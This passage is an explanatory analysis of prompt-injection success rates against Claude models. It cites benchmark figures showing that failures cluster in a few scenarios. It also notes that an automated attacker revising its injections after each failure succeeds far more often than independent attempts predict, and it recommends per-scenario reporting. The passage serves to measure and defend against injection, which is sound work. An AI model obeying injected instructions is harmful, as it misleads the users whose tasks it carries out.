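Other results show the same clustering, more strongly as attempts accumulate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical screen without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time in one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If those attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded.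 Anthropic's later screen tests used 14 scenarios, and 11 of 14 is 78.6%, so three scenarios may have withstood every attempt.

In Anthropic's July tests of Opus 5, successful attacks were clustered in a few scenarios. If every browser attempt had independently had a 3.70% chance of success, about 40 of the 129 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 11 did. When the model operated a computer screen, all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from a single scenario.

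#### Attackers who learn

An attacker who revises the text after each failure can succeed more often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. In Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 tests without a detector, the original injections succeeded 4.0% of the time. At that rate, eight independent attempts would produce at least one success about 28% of the time, but their automated attacker succeeded within eight attempts in 78.9% of tasks. The formula therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit in general.

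If 1,000 agents each read one attack and the average success rate is 0.2%, the expected number of misled agents is two, whether the failures are independent or clustered. Clustering does affect which users are at risk. If all the failures come from one kind of task, users who never ask for that task are safe, and those who do face a rate much higher than 0.2%. A builder should therefore publish the attack success rate for each scenario beside the average, and fix or disable the worst scenario first.
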